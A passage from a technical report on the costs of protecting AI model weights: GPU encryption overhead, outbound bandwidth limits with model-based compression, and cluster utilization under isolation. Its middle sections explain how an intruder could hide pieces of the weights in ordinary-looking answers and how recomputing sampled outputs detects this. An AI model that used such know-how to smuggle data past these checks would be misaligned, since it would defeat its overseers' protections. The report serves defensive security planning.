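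Prefill traffic does seem to matter in another of the paper's tests, which used 256-token answers and prompts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. MiniMax-M2.7, with its attention layers split across pairs of GPUs, lost 9.0% with the shortest prompts and 14.5% with the longest. Qwen3.5-397B, which used only expert and data parallelism, lost 11.1% with the shortest and 1.9% with the longest. By the same calculation as before, the extra time per request grew from 0.7 to 3.1 seconds for MiniMax-M2.7 and stayed near one second for Qwen3.5-397B. This supports the paper's advice to prefer expert and data parallelism for long prompts. But the two setups also differed in model and GPU count (four versus eight), so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the splitting method.

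Verma and Drean provide a cleaner comparison. They ran one large open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, on a server with eight B300s, and changed how many GPUs shared each layer:

| Parallel requests | Loss with four-way tensor parallelism | Loss with eight-way tensor parallelism |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 54% |
| 4 | 36% | 57% |
| 128 | 27% | 32% |

At every load tested, encryption reduced performance more when the model was split across eight GPUs than across four. The paper recommends running two four-GPU copies of a model instead of one eight-GPU copy if the model fits on four GPUs, particularly when the server is lightly loaded.

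These losses are also far higher than those Asad and Grunseid measured. With a single request, Asad and Grunseid's patched eight-GPU server had no measurable loss, while Verma and Drean's server lost about half its speed. Both teams used the same version of NVIDIA's driver. The most likely reason for the gap is the serving software, since Verma and Drean ran standard vLLM, in which each submission and each blocked copy delays the next token. They also found that submitting work to a B300 in a multi-GPU group had about twice the overhead of submitting it to a single protected GPU.

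Good software may avoid most of the fixed delay per exchange. Adding 10 microseconds to each of 120 all-reduces would add 1.2 milliseconds to every token. That would have been easy to see on the patched server, which generated a token about every 5.8 milliseconds for a single request. For a service that has not tuned its software, Verma and Drean suggest planning for a loss of roughly 25–30% on heavily loaded Blackwell GPUs and 14% on Hopper.

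NVIDIA published its own results in July 2026, using patched SGLang on a B300 server with Qwen3.5-397B:

| Parallel requests | Loss with 1,024-token prompts | Loss with 8,192-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

All answers were 1,024 tokens long. The average loss was 3.9%, which is small and broadly agrees with Asad and Grunseid's results. Only two of the 14 combinations reached 98% of normal performance, the figure NVIDIA advertises as "up to 98%". With the shorter prompts, the loss grew with load for most of the range, as it would if traffic between GPUs were taking up more of each step.

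NVIDIA does not report how many of the server's eight GPUs ran the model or how it split the work among them. It lists time to first token among the measurements it collected but gives no figures for it. The unencrypted baseline ran without SGLang's symmetric-memory option, which can speed up exchanges between GPUs, so a fully tuned unencrypted server might have outperformed the encrypted one by more.

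### Training on eight GPUs

Two teams have measured training on real eight-GPU servers. The bf16 and FP8 formats in the table store numbers in 16 and 8 bits. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights of an existing model, while LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

| Test | GPUs | Increase in step time | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, 43-billion mixture-of-experts model | B200 | 11% | 10% |
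| Same team, 41-billion dense model, bf16 | B200 | 13% | 12% |
| Same team, 41-billion dense model, FP8 | B200 | 24% | 19% |
| Verma and Drean, Gemma 4 31B, full fine-tuning | H200 | 22% | 18% |
| Same team, Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | H200 | 48% | 32% |
| Same team, Llama 3.3 70B, full fine-tuning | B300 | 27% | 21% |
| Same team, Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | B300 | 42% | 30% |

Asad and Grunseid's headline overhead of 10–13% omits their FP8 result of 24%. They say the FP8 overhead is higher because 8-bit arithmetic shortens the step, so communication takes up more of it. But in their test, even without encryption, the FP8 step took longer than the bf16 step (14.5 seconds against 13.95). A developer would have no reason to use FP8 if it made training slower, so the 24% figure is a poor guide to well-tuned FP8 training. Their reasoning could still hold where FP8 does save time, and the overhead there might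 well exceed 13%.

They also attribute the entire training overhead to encrypted exchanges between GPUs. Lower all-reduce bandwidth alone could lengthen a step by at most 18.6%, so it cannot fully explain the 24% increase with FP8. For it to explain the overhead in the dense bf16 run, the GPUs would have had to spend about 70% of a normal step waiting for communication. The fixed delay per exchange and the loss of in-switch addition probably account for some of the difference.

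The H200 results support the same conclusion. H200s do not encrypt NVLink, so the 18% loss in full fine-tuning must have come from other sources, such as submitting work and moving data to and from the CPU. This fixed overhead affects LoRA more because each step involves less calculation but nearly as much coordination.

The bf16 and mixture-of-experts results are probably the better guide to the initial training of a large model. Those runs used Megatron, software for training large models, and each step involved a lot of arithmetic. Frontier developers also have the engineers to remove avoidable delays. Verma and Drean tested standard fine-tuning recipes, so their results are more indicative of what an ordinary customer would lose, though they ran each mode only once.

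### The 41-fold slowdown reported in 2025

A year earlier, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported a much larger overhead. Confidential computing made a training step for GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, take 41.6 times as long on four GPUs. The average across six models was 8.7 times as long.

Lee and colleagues imitated NVIDIA's protection for groups of GPUs rather than measuring it directly, because NVIDIA had not yet released a driver that supported it. They wrote GPU programs that encrypted and authenticated every message, and added them to ordinary data-parallel training. They checked the imitation against a single H100 in CC mode, so the check did not cover exchanges between GPUs.

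The training setup multiplied the overhead of encryption by requiring many cryptographic operations per step. In a ring all-reduce, data travels around a circle of GPUs, and every GPU has to decrypt what it receives and encrypt what it sends. With *n* GPUs, each GPU performs 4 × (*n* − 1) cryptographic operations per all-reduce, or 12 in a group of four. The software also sent gradients in many small pieces so that it could start sending before it had calculated them all. GPT-2 XL therefore needed 142 all-reduces per step, which required 142 × 12 = 1,704 operations per GPU. Each GPU processed only one training example per step, so it did little training computation relative to this overhead.

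Larger pieces removed most of the slowdown. When Lee and colleagues raised the piece size from 44 to about 430 megabytes, a step took 3.03 times as long as normal on four GPUs and 1.62 times as long on two. Dividing the weights among the GPUs instead of giving each a full copy raised the running time by 21% on two GPUs.

The rest of the gap comes mainly from the imitation encryption. Without it, the all-reduces took up at most 2.6% of the step. With it, the whole step took 41.6 times as long, so it must have made this communication roughly 1,500 times slower. In the B200 all-reduce test, communication took only 1.19 times as long with encryption. At that rate, GPT-2 XL's step would have grown by about 0.5%, plus perhaps two milliseconds for the fixed delays.

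In the study, the GPUs encrypted the gradients themselves and sent them over NVLink, while the training examples took the slower encrypted path through the CPU. This contradicts the explanation in the blog post *GPU Confidential Computing*, which says the gradients had to pass through the CPU path and were limited to about 4 gigabytes per second.

Lee and colleagues assumed a stronger attacker than Hopper's Protected PCIe mode is designed to stop, one who can tap the links between GPUs. Protected PCIe relies on those links being secure, so Hopper's lower overhead comes with less protection. Blackwell's encrypted NVLink protects against that attack, and the measured training slowdowns on it are still far below a factor of 41.

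### Beyond one server

NVIDIA supports CC mode on up to eight B200s or B300s at a time, and none of the benchmarks uses more than eight GPUs. In a frontier training run, most pairs of GPUs can communicate only over a network.

Network cards in AI clusters normally read and write GPU memory directly, a technique called GPUDirect RDMA. Asad and Grunseid report that CC mode blocked it on their system. Data bound for another server had to go from the GPU to the CPU, across the network to the other server's CPU, and then to its GPU. It passed through the bounce buffers at about 10 gigabytes per second. They did not measure how much this slows training.

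Encryption could slow transfers between servers more than anything measured inside a server. A 400-gigabit network connection, a common choice for each GPU in a large cluster, can carry 50 gigabytes per second, five times as much as the encrypted path. If GPUs normally spend 10% of a step waiting for the network, and those transfers took five times as long, the step would take 40% longer. Careful software might avoid much of this slowdown. Yin and Wang raised the bandwidth of the encrypted path on a B300 server to 34–40 gigabytes per second by running many transfers in separate processes. But nobody has shown that this works during a large training run, when the CPUs are also busy with other work.

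Inference across servers has a similar problem. Large services often run prefill and decode on separate servers and send the stored results of each prompt from one to the other. Sending one gigabyte of these results would take about 0.1 seconds over the encrypted path, compared with 0.02 seconds over a direct 50-gigabyte-per-second connection. Asad and Grunseid did not test this arrangement either. They expect TDISP to allow direct transfers again once both the GPU and the network card support it.

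Newer hardware extends encryption from a server to a whole rack. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and VentureBeat describes it as the first system to encrypt all the connections at that scale. NVIDIA lists it as in full production. A rack like this could keep far more of a model's traffic on fast links, so fewer exchanges would need the slower route through the CPU.

No public measurements of the overhead of encryption across a full rack seem to exist yet. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* repeats the 98% figure from the B300 test. The same page promotes Confidential Bare Metal, an option for frontier developers that protects models on other companies' infrastructure. As of December 2026, NVIDIA's *Confidential Compute* blog page listed no full-rack benchmark. A developer planning a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would therefore have to extrapolate from tests of eight GPUs,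 without knowing the overhead of encrypted traffic between racks.

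## Calculations of what outbound bandwidth limits cost

Unlike encryption, which slows data moving between chips, an egress limit restricts only what leaves the data center, so it does not slow the GPUs. The operator does need extra computing to compress and check the output, and must give up some products and research that need more bandwidth than the limit allows. Almost all the cost figures are calculated rather than measured, and they depend on how much text a data center sends out, which outsiders can only estimate.

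### The minimum time to remove the weights

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt set out the case for such limits in 2024. Rinberg (2026), in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, returned to it with traffic estimates and tests of compression. Since a thief cannot remove data faster than the limit allows, a theft takes at least:

minimum time = size of the weights / egress limit

The limit cannot be lower than the service's legitimate output, but the operator can compress that output before it reaches the cable. The operator also needs headroom for busy periods, so:

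egress limit = daily output × headroom / compression factor

Suppose the weights take up 5 TB and the data center sends out 1 TB of text a day. Tenfold compression shrinks the text to 0.1 TB, so a limit with twofold headroom would be 0.2 TB a day. Sending out the weights would then take at least 25 days. Without compression, the limit would have to be 2 TB a day, and sending them out could take as little as 2.5 days.

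A limit of 0.2 TB a day averages about 19 megabits per second, which is slower than many home internet connections. A 400-gigabit-per-second network connection could transfer 5 TB in 100 seconds.

The 25-day figure assumes that the thief uses the entire limit, which would leave customers with no answers. A commenter on Rinberg's post objected that somebody would notice. If normal traffic continued, only the spare 0.1 TB a day would be available and the theft would take 50 days. Rinberg agreed that the time scales this way, so an intruder who controlled a tenth of the outgoing traffic would need ten times as long.

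Keeping copies of the weights at several sites weakens the protection. If five sites each have a 0.2 TB limit and an intruder controls all five, the minimum time to steal the weights drops from 25 days to five. The intruder can shorten this further by compressing the weights.

The limit only delays theft, so it helps little unless the developer can detect an intrusion and shut it down within the 25 days. It also barely delays the theft of small files. Rinberg gives the example of a company that runs a public model with a private 100-megabyte adapter, a small set of added weights. With 1 gigabyte of normal output a day, a thief could copy the adapter out in 2.4 hours.

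### How much text leaves a data center

Rinberg guessed that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day. The guess is based on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models and handled about 1 trillion tokens a day in November 2025. Rinberg assumed that each token takes up 2 bytes, that half of the tokens are output, and that OpenAI produces four times as much output as OpenRouter handles. Those assumptions give 4 TB, because a trillion tokens at 2 bytes each take up 2 TB, not the 500 GB stated in the post. But the output share is probably lower than half. A commenter estimated a tenth from OpenRouter's numbers, which would give 0.8 TB, close to the original guess.

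The same commenter also made an estimate for Google, which processed about a quadrillion tokens in July 2025. A tenth of that is about 7 TB a day, or 0.7 TB for each of ten data centers, though the number of data centers was another guess. Google's monthly total had doubled since May and would be 16 times larger after eight more months of growth at that rate. The commenter settled on 1–10 TB of output per data center per day and 1–10 TB of weights, and Rinberg largely agreed.

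With tenfold compression and twofold headroom, those ranges give very different results:

| Weights | Daily output | Egress limit per day | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 10 TB | 2 TB | 12 hours |
| 1 TB | 1 TB | 0.2 TB | 5 days |
| 10 TB | 10 TB | 2 TB | 5 days |
| 5 TB | 1 TB | 0.2 TB | 25 days |
| 10 TB | 1 TB | 0.2 TB | 50 days |

Half a day might not be enough time to investigate an alarm, while 50 days probably would be. A developer knows its own traffic, so it can do this calculation exactly, but it would have to redo the calculation often because the minimum time halves whenever output doubles and the weights stay the same size.

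Limiting outbound bandwidth works best for a very large model with modest traffic. Doubts about it grew when developers turned to smaller models, which take less time to steal and are cheap enough to run that they can generate far more text. Reasoning models partly offset this because much of what they write is working notes that don't need to be sent to users.

### Compression experiments

The method behind the tenfold figure runs a copy of a small language model at each end of the cable. Both copies predict the next token, and the sender transmits only enough information to identify the actual one. A token that the model gave probability *p* takes about −log₂(*p*) bits, which is 0.15 bits at a probability of 90% and about 10 bits at 1 in 1,000. An uncompressed token takes about 15–17 bits.

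*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, which Rinberg wrote with colleagues from Harvard, Cambridge and Anthropic, tests this on real conversations between users and chatbots. The team sorted the conversations by topic and trained an adapter for Mistral-7B, a small open model, on each of ten topics. They then compressed conversations that were not in the adapters' training data. The last column of this table applies their results to the example of 5 TB of weights, 1 TB of daily output and twofold headroom.

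| Method | Compressed size / original size | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | 1 | 2.5 days |
| Gzip, a standard compression program | 0.77 | 3 days |
| Mistral-7B | 0.18 | 14 days |
| Mistral-7B, adapter chosen from the prompt | 0.10 | 25 days |
| Mistral-7B, adapter for the correct topic | 0.09 | 28 days |

Gzip looks better, at 0.44, when the original size is measured in bytes of text. The table instead uses the size of the token IDs, which matches the 2 bytes per token in the traffic estimates.

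Using an adapter for the wrong topic does limited harm, since compression still reached 0.13. The type of text matters more, as role-play compressed to 0.05 while Wikipedia articles reached only 0.15 even with adapters. The conversations also came from older chatbots. A current frontier model's output may be harder for a small model to predict, which would make compression worse.

Asking the large model to shorten its answers saves more bandwidth. On 90 competition mathematics problems, full solutions from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 compressed to 0.073 of their original size. Succinct rewrites took up 0.039 of that original size, roughly halving the traffic. Choosing the most compressible of ten versions lowered this to 0.034, with about the same share of correct answers. The tests did not measure whether the explanations were still clear.

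The paper's title refers to a more extreme method that sends only ten bits past the limit. A small model outside the limit drafts an answer and asks the large model ten yes/no questions about it, and the large model sends back only the ten replies. With this method, the small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, solved 7–38% of the problems on harder benchmarks that it had failed and Opus had solved. On easier benchmarks it solved 23–72%.

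Haiku achieved much of that gain without the large model, doing nearly as well on most of the easier benchmarks when it answered its own questions. In a more realistic version where Opus could not see the correct answers, the average success rate across eight benchmarks was 22.0% with Opus's replies and 21.9% with Haiku's own. Rinberg calculates that the method could stretch a one-day theft to 250 days if it worked every time, but says it is not ready for production.

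### The computing cost of compression

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* does not report how much compute compression takes, but it can be roughly estimated from parameter counts, because the work a model does per token is approximately proportional to the number of parameters it uses. If the large model uses 200 billion parameters per token, a 7-billion-parameter compressor adds about 3.5% to its compute at each end of the cable, or 7% in total. The total rises to 28% if the large model uses only 50 billion.

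These estimates may be too high. The sender already has the finished text, so the small model can process many tokens at once, which is more efficient than generating them one by one. The receiving end can also use cheaper hardware outside the secure area. Gzip uses almost no compute by comparison, but in the example it extends the minimum time by less than a day.

Rewriting costs more because the large model has to generate extra text. The short versions were about a quarter as long as the originals, so each rewrite adds about 25% to the text the model generates. Ten rewrites would add about 250%, for only 13% less traffic than a single rewrite. Training the model to answer briefly would probably be cheaper than either.

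Both copies of the small model must also calculate exactly the same probabilities, because tiny rounding differences between machines can garble everything after the first mistake. Matching the hardware, software and batch sizes at both ends prevents this but leaves the operator less freedom to schedule work efficiently. The operator can instead send extra bits for error correction, which in one test raised the traffic from a theoretical minimum of 0.45 bits per token to 0.75. Adding the same 0.3 bits per token to ordinary chat, which compresses to about 1.4, would reduce the 25 days to about 20.

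Compression can also delay answers. One version of the method packs about 64 tokens into a block, and the receiver cannot read any of them until the block arrives. At 100 tokens per second, the user would wait about 0.6 seconds longer for the first word.

### Limits at Anthropic and in the SL5 standard

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the egress limits that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as one of more than 100 new security controls. Anthropic called the limits preliminary and more experimental than its other main controls, and did not publish their size or cost. It reported that 5.2% of its employees work in security and related roles, but that figure covers the whole security program.

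Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until removing the weights undetected would be very difficult, so they were not yet that strict at the time of the report. Setting them had already helped by forcing the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. That work is probably a large part of the initial cost. Anthropic also saw the limits as preparation for air-gapped networks, in case those become necessary. A commenter on Rinberg's post noted that the company's February 2026 risk report refers to "multi-terabyte model weights", which would put Anthropic's models in the range where a limit can help.

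The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues calls for a hardware cap on outbound bandwidth, which an intruder cannot raise by taking over the servers' software. Rinberg estimates that a limiter needs fewer than 200 lines of code, or just a slow enough cable. Such a simple device is easy to check and cheap compared with the GPUs behind it.

One of the draft's ways to save bandwidth is to withhold reasoning tokens, which a reasoning model writes while working out its answer. If a model writes nine reasoning tokens for every answer token, withholding them cuts traffic by 90% and needs no extra computing. Customers could no longer inspect the reasoning, and any staff or software monitoring it for misbehavior would have to work inside the bandwidth-limited network.

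### Checking answers for hidden data

To avoid unusual traffic, an intruder might hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes a check in which the service records each prompt and answer, along with the seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices. A separate, trusted server then recomputes a random sample of the answers and looks for tokens that the model should not have chosen.

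Recomputing an answer is cheaper than generating it. The trusted server already has the full text, so it can process all the tokens together in a single prefill pass. Rinberg and colleagues put the hardware efficiency of decode at a third to a fifth of that of prefill. If a service spends a share *p* of its computing on prefill and checks a share *s* of its answers, and prefill is four times as efficient, the added computing is:

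verification cost = *s* × (*p* + (1 − *p*) / 4)

When prefill takes 20% of computing, checking 1% of answers adds 0.4% to total computing, checking 10% adds 4%, and checking all of them adds 40%. The overhead is higher for services with long prompts, because the trusted server has to reprocess each prompt in full.

Checking a small sample of messages may be enough. Rinberg and colleagues assume an average message of 2 kilobytes, so moving 1 TB takes at least 500 million messages. To have checked 1,000 of the thief's messages by the time 1% of the weights has left, a developer would need to sample about one message in 5,000, which would add less than 0.01% to its computing. Checking every answer before release would cost far more and make users wait.

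In tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, the check limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of the traffic. For a service that sends out 1 TB a day, that is less than 5 GB a day, so stealing 5 TB without detection would take at least 1,000 days. The 25 days calculated from the egress limit assume a thief who doesn't mind being detected, so the two figures don't multiply.

False alarms are likely to cost more than the recomputation. Rounding differences can change the choice between two nearly tied tokens even when nothing is wrong. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested four models and found mismatches in 0.4–1.75% of the tokens in honest answers, with at least one mismatch in 41–87% of those answers.

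The 2025 paper left developers to decide when mismatches should trigger an alarm. When Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set the alarm to go off at the first token that the paper's rules class as dangerous, it went off in nearly every honest series of 250 answers. Their own method combines evidence across answers and raised no false alarms in the same tests, although it missed some slow leaks. Its setup needed only 250 honest answers per model, but may have to be repeated after a change to the model, the serving software or the mix of prompts, all of which frontier developers change often.

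The scheme also needs tamper-proof records and a trusted server, which holds its own copy of the weights that must be protected too. Some of this spending has a second use, because the same checks can reveal bugs in the serving software.

### Peaks, images and research data

Adding headroom to the limit shortens the protection time but doesn't cost money. A limit that applies every second has to accommodate the busiest second of the day. If peak traffic is three times the average, threefold headroom reduces the 25 days to about 17. Rinberg suggests a limiter that allows short bursts but enforces a fixed total over a longer period, such as a day. The headroom then only has to cover unusually busy days.

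However, a service that used up a fixed daily allowance at 10 p.m. would have to stop for two hours or switch customers to a weaker model with a looser limit. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes permanently stricter limits for more capable models. This helps only if the weaker models would be much less dangerous if stolen.

Images and video are harder to fit within the limit because their usual file formats are already compressed. If text takes 2 bytes per token and compresses tenfold, a 1-megabyte image uses as much of the limit as 5 million tokens. A limit of 0.2 TB a day would allow 200,000 such images, or about 5,300 one-minute videos at 5 megabits per second, with nothing left for text. A company with a popular image or video generator would have to run it outside the limit, on separate hardware and with weaker protection for its weights.

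Prompts and uploaded documents do not count toward an egress limit because they travel inward. This helps considerably with AI agents, which read much more than they write. Rinberg informally estimated, based on about 20 AI safety researchers, that the models received about 20 times as much data as they sent back.

The limit would restrict research data the most. Researchers who study how a model works often record its internal values. A model with 100 layers and 10,000 two-byte values per layer produces 2 megabytes of this data per token, so the daily limit would cover 100,000 tokens, about the length of one novel. Researchers would have to analyze the data inside the secure area, with computers and software there, and take out only summaries. Detailed server logs would also have to stay inside.

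The connection would also be too slow for sending new versions of the model to another site, since transferring 5 TB of weights would take 25 days. The developer would need a separate route, such as encrypted drives under guard or a protected link between secure sites. A developer that updates its models every few weeks would use that route regularly, so the route would need at least as much protection as the main connection.

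### Training across sites

An egress limit is easiest to apply to a training cluster that fits in one data center, because the cluster serves no customers and its progress reports are small. At 1 megabit per second, removing 5 TB would take more than a year.

Training across two or more sites is much harder because, in ordinary data-parallel training, the sites have to exchange gradients as large as the model at every step. Sending 1 TB takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second and 20 seconds at 400 gigabits per second.

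In low-communication training, the sites exchange data less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the sites then combine the accumulated changes. The table assumes that a step takes 20 seconds, that each exchange sends 1 TB in each direction, and that the GPUs wait for the exchange to finish.

| Connection | Time to send 1 TB | Training time, exchange every step | Training time, exchange every 500 steps |
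|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 4,001 times normal | 9 times normal |
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 41 times normal | 8% longer |
| 400 Gbit/s | 20 seconds | 2 times normal | 0.2% longer |

If sites exchange data every 500 steps, a 10-gigabit connection becomes practical, which could save a developer from building a much faster one. Sites can hide some of the delay by training while they send data, but a 100-megabit connection is still far too slow, because each exchange takes eight times as long as the 500 steps between exchanges.

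A connection fast enough for training may offer little protection against theft of the weights. If the sites exchange updates as large as the weights every three hours, the connection must be able to carry the weights in three hours, however large the model is. If the updates were a tenth of that size, a connection just fast enough for training would take 30 hours to carry the weights. To extend that to 25 days with full-size updates, the sites could combine their work only once every 25 days.

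The sites would therefore have to form one secure area, joined by a protected high-speed link, and the strict egress limit would apply to connections to everywhere else. The developer would have to encrypt the link and secure the equipment at both ends. An intruder at one site could use the link to reach the other, so the weaker site would determine the security of both.

Low-communication training requires every site to be large enough to train a full copy of the model. The copies also drift apart between exchanges, so the combined model may learn less from the same amount of data. How much less depends on the number of sites and the time between exchanges, and a developer would have to measure it for its own model. If the model needed 5% more training to reach the same quality, the computing bill for the run would rise by 5%, which is more than the cost of the GPU time lost waiting on a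 400-gigabit link every 500 steps.

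## Queueing models and cluster records on lost utilization

Isolating a cluster can leave more of its GPUs idle, because free GPUs in one security zone cannot take on excess work from another. It does not slow the GPUs themselves. For a large developer, random variation in demand probably adds only a percent or two to the hardware it needs. Daily peaks matter much more, because the same work could need about 30% more GPUs if research jobs cannot use inference hardware during quiet hours. In cluster records, this kind of borrowing recovers a lot of capacity, though most of the records come from companies whose workloads differ from a frontier developer's.

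### Random variation and the square-root rule

When requests arrive at random, a service needs more servers than its average load would occupy. Van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, explain a standard rule for how many:

servers = λ + β × √λ

Here λ is the number of servers that the average load would keep busy, and β is a safety factor the operator chooses. The square root appears because random demand with an average of λ typically fluctuates by about √λ. With β = 2, roughly 2–3% of requests wait.

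Suppose ten groups each have an average load of 100 servers. With β = 2, each group needs 100 + 2√100 = 120 servers, or 1,200 in total. A single pool for all ten has an average load of 1,000 and needs 1,000 + 2√1,000, or about 1,063 servers. The pool needs fewer servers because a surge in one group often coincides with a lull in another. Its servers are busy 94% of the time, compared with 83% for the separate groups.

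The benefit of pooling shrinks as the groups grow:

| Average load per group | Servers for ten separate groups | Servers for one pool | Extra servers when separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,200 | 1,063 | 12.9% |
| 1,000 | 10,632 | 10,200 | 4.2% |
| 10,000 | 102,000 | 100,632 | 1.4% |

By this rule, splitting a frontier-scale inference service into a few large zones requires few extra GPUs. But the rule assumes that each job occupies one server, so it understates the extra GPUs needed for big research jobs. If every job needs 256 GPUs and each of ten zones has an average load of 10,000 GPUs, each zone runs only about 39 jobs at a time. With the same safety factor, separate zones then need 20% more GPUs than one pool. In practice, few developers would buy that many. Research jobs can wait in a queue, so the split would mostly make them wait longer.

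Real traffic also has sharper bursts than the rule assumes. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that in three five-minute windows from a day of Microsoft's language-model traffic, the rate in the busiest second was 1.6 to 4.2 times the window's average. Pooling helps with such bursts if they hit different groups at different times, but not if the same event sends everyone to the service at once.

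### Daily peaks and borrowed GPUs

In the Microsoft trace, the rate in the busiest minute of the day was 1.7 times the average. A service with just enough hardware for that minute would use 59% of it on average. Serving ten groups of customers instead of one wouldn't raise that percentage if they all work office hours, because their demand would peak at the same time of day and the combined peak would be ten times as high.

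Serving customers on several continents evens out demand over the day, though not completely. In *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, Alderson (2026) reports that Anthropic made usage between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time count more heavily toward subscribers' limits. Europeans and Americans are both at work for much of that period, and Anthropic wanted to move some of their demand to hours when it had spare capacity.

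Developers usually fill idle GPUs with research jobs when inference demand is low. Suppose a developer needs 1,000 GPUs for inference at peak demand and 700 on average, and has enough flexible research work to occupy another 300 GPUs around the clock.

| | Research can use idle inference GPUs | Research cannot use them |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs for inference | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Additional GPUs for research | 0 | 300 |
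| Average share of GPUs in use | 100% | 77% |

The barrier lowers relative utilization to 0.77, so the developer has to buy 30% more GPUs for the same work, a cost multiplier of 1.30 before any other losses. The multiplier for the inference cluster alone would be 1 / 0.7, or 1.43, but that leaves out the research GPUs, which stay full.

Assuming that research fills every idle hour is optimistic, because jobs take time to start and stop. If research could use only 90% of those hours, the barrier would require 27% more GPUs rather than 30%. If the original 1,000 GPUs belong to a company fleet of 5,000, buying 300 more enlarges the whole fleet by only 6%.

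A developer can avoid most of this loss by putting inference and flexible work inside the same boundary. Evaluations and training data generation are good candidates because no customer is waiting for the results. Experimental research is harder to include because researchers change their code constantly, while RAND's secure inference design depends on fixed software.

Gao and colleagues, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba, built ROSE, a system that runs some reinforcement learning rollouts on GPUs that are also serving customers. Rollouts are a model's attempts at tasks, and the model learns from their results. They took over 70% of the training time in the team's tests. ROSE gives customers' requests priority. It keeps both the model in training and the model serving customers in GPU memory, because reloading one takes tens of seconds.

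ROSE's training throughput was 1.3–3.3 times that of systems with a fixed set of GPUs, and the service to customers still met its response-time targets. This comparison treats the borrowed GPUs as free, which is fair only if they would otherwise have been idle. The tests were small, with at most 48 training GPUs and 64 serving GPUs. For a secured developer, the main obstacle is that ROSE repeatedly sends updated weights from the training cluster to the serving cluster, which a boundary between the two could block.

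### Allocated GPUs, busy GPUs and peak arithmetic

Published utilization figures range from about 5% to over 90%, partly because they measure different things:

- The allocation ratio is the share of GPUs that jobs have claimed, whether or not the jobs are doing anything.
- The busy share is the percentage of time that a GPU is running a program.
- Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the arithmetic that a model needs, divided by the most the chips could have done in the same time.

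If a team reserves a GPU for 24 hours, runs a job for 12 of them and averages 40% of the GPU's peak arithmetic throughput during the job, the GPU is 100% allocated and 50% busy, and its model FLOPs utilization (MFU) for the day is 20%.

The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* reports that xAI had an MFU of about 11% on roughly 500,000 GPUs. A researcher at a rival company called that appallingly low, but said most competitors struggled to exceed 40%. Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* gives figures of 43–46% for Meta and Google. Its headline presents MFU as the share of GPUs in use, but MFU measures arithmetic throughput, so a cluster can run every GPU all day and still have an MFU of 11%.

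Many cluster studies instead report the utilization of streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the processing units inside a GPU. The term "SM utilization" also has more than one meaning. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) uses it for how close the SMs come to their maximum throughput, and distinguishes that from how long they have any work at all.

The cost multiplier depends on the share of time a GPU spends on useful work. Allocation overstates this share because a reserved GPU may sit idle. MFU and SM utilization can greatly understate it because decode leaves many arithmetic units unused even on a fully occupied GPU.

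### Alibaba's shared cluster

*Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest recent record, covering six months of activity on 155,410 GPUs shared by 81 Alibaba departments. High-priority jobs, mainly online inference and training, claimed 68% of GPU capacity on average. Low-priority jobs raised the figure to 93%.

Alibaba charges less for low-priority jobs, which must give up their GPUs when high-priority jobs need them. Departments had reserved extra capacity for daily peaks, equipment failures and special events, and Alibaba gives them rebates for releasing it temporarily. The released capacity reached 10,000 GPU-hours around midnight, and other jobs used 90% of it on average. When a department reclaimed a GPU, the job using it took an average of 13 seconds to release it.

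If isolation kept out all the low-priority work, relative utilization would be 68 / 93, or 0.73, and the multiplier would be 1.37. That is close to the 1.30 in the invented example but probably too high for a real secured cluster, because an isolated zone would have some flexible work of its own. The zone's owner would also buy fewer GPUs if they expected to run only high-priority jobs.

GPUs allocated to online inference had a median SM utilization of only 6%. Conventional models, such as those that recommend products, accounted for roughly 70% of the GPU-hours used for online inference, so the figure is a poor estimate of utilization for a busy chatbot. Li and colleagues report 26% for Alibaba's Qwen language models but 5% for generative AI inference as a whole, and they do not explain the difference.

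In the same data, Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, also found that 52.7% of about 40 million execution records belonged to jobs that were placed on a machine but never became ready to run. Each record counts equally regardless of duration, so this does not mean that the cluster wasted half its GPU time. In a simulation that weighted jobs by size, jobs that never became ready held 43.6% of the GPUs, though that figure doesn't account for duration either.

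Academic clusters show similar waste. On the research cluster in *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), half of the jobs averaged less than 5% SM utilization while holding GPUs that nobody else could use. All of these clusters were shared, so isolation did not cause their low utilization, which also belongs in the baseline.

### Pooling many models

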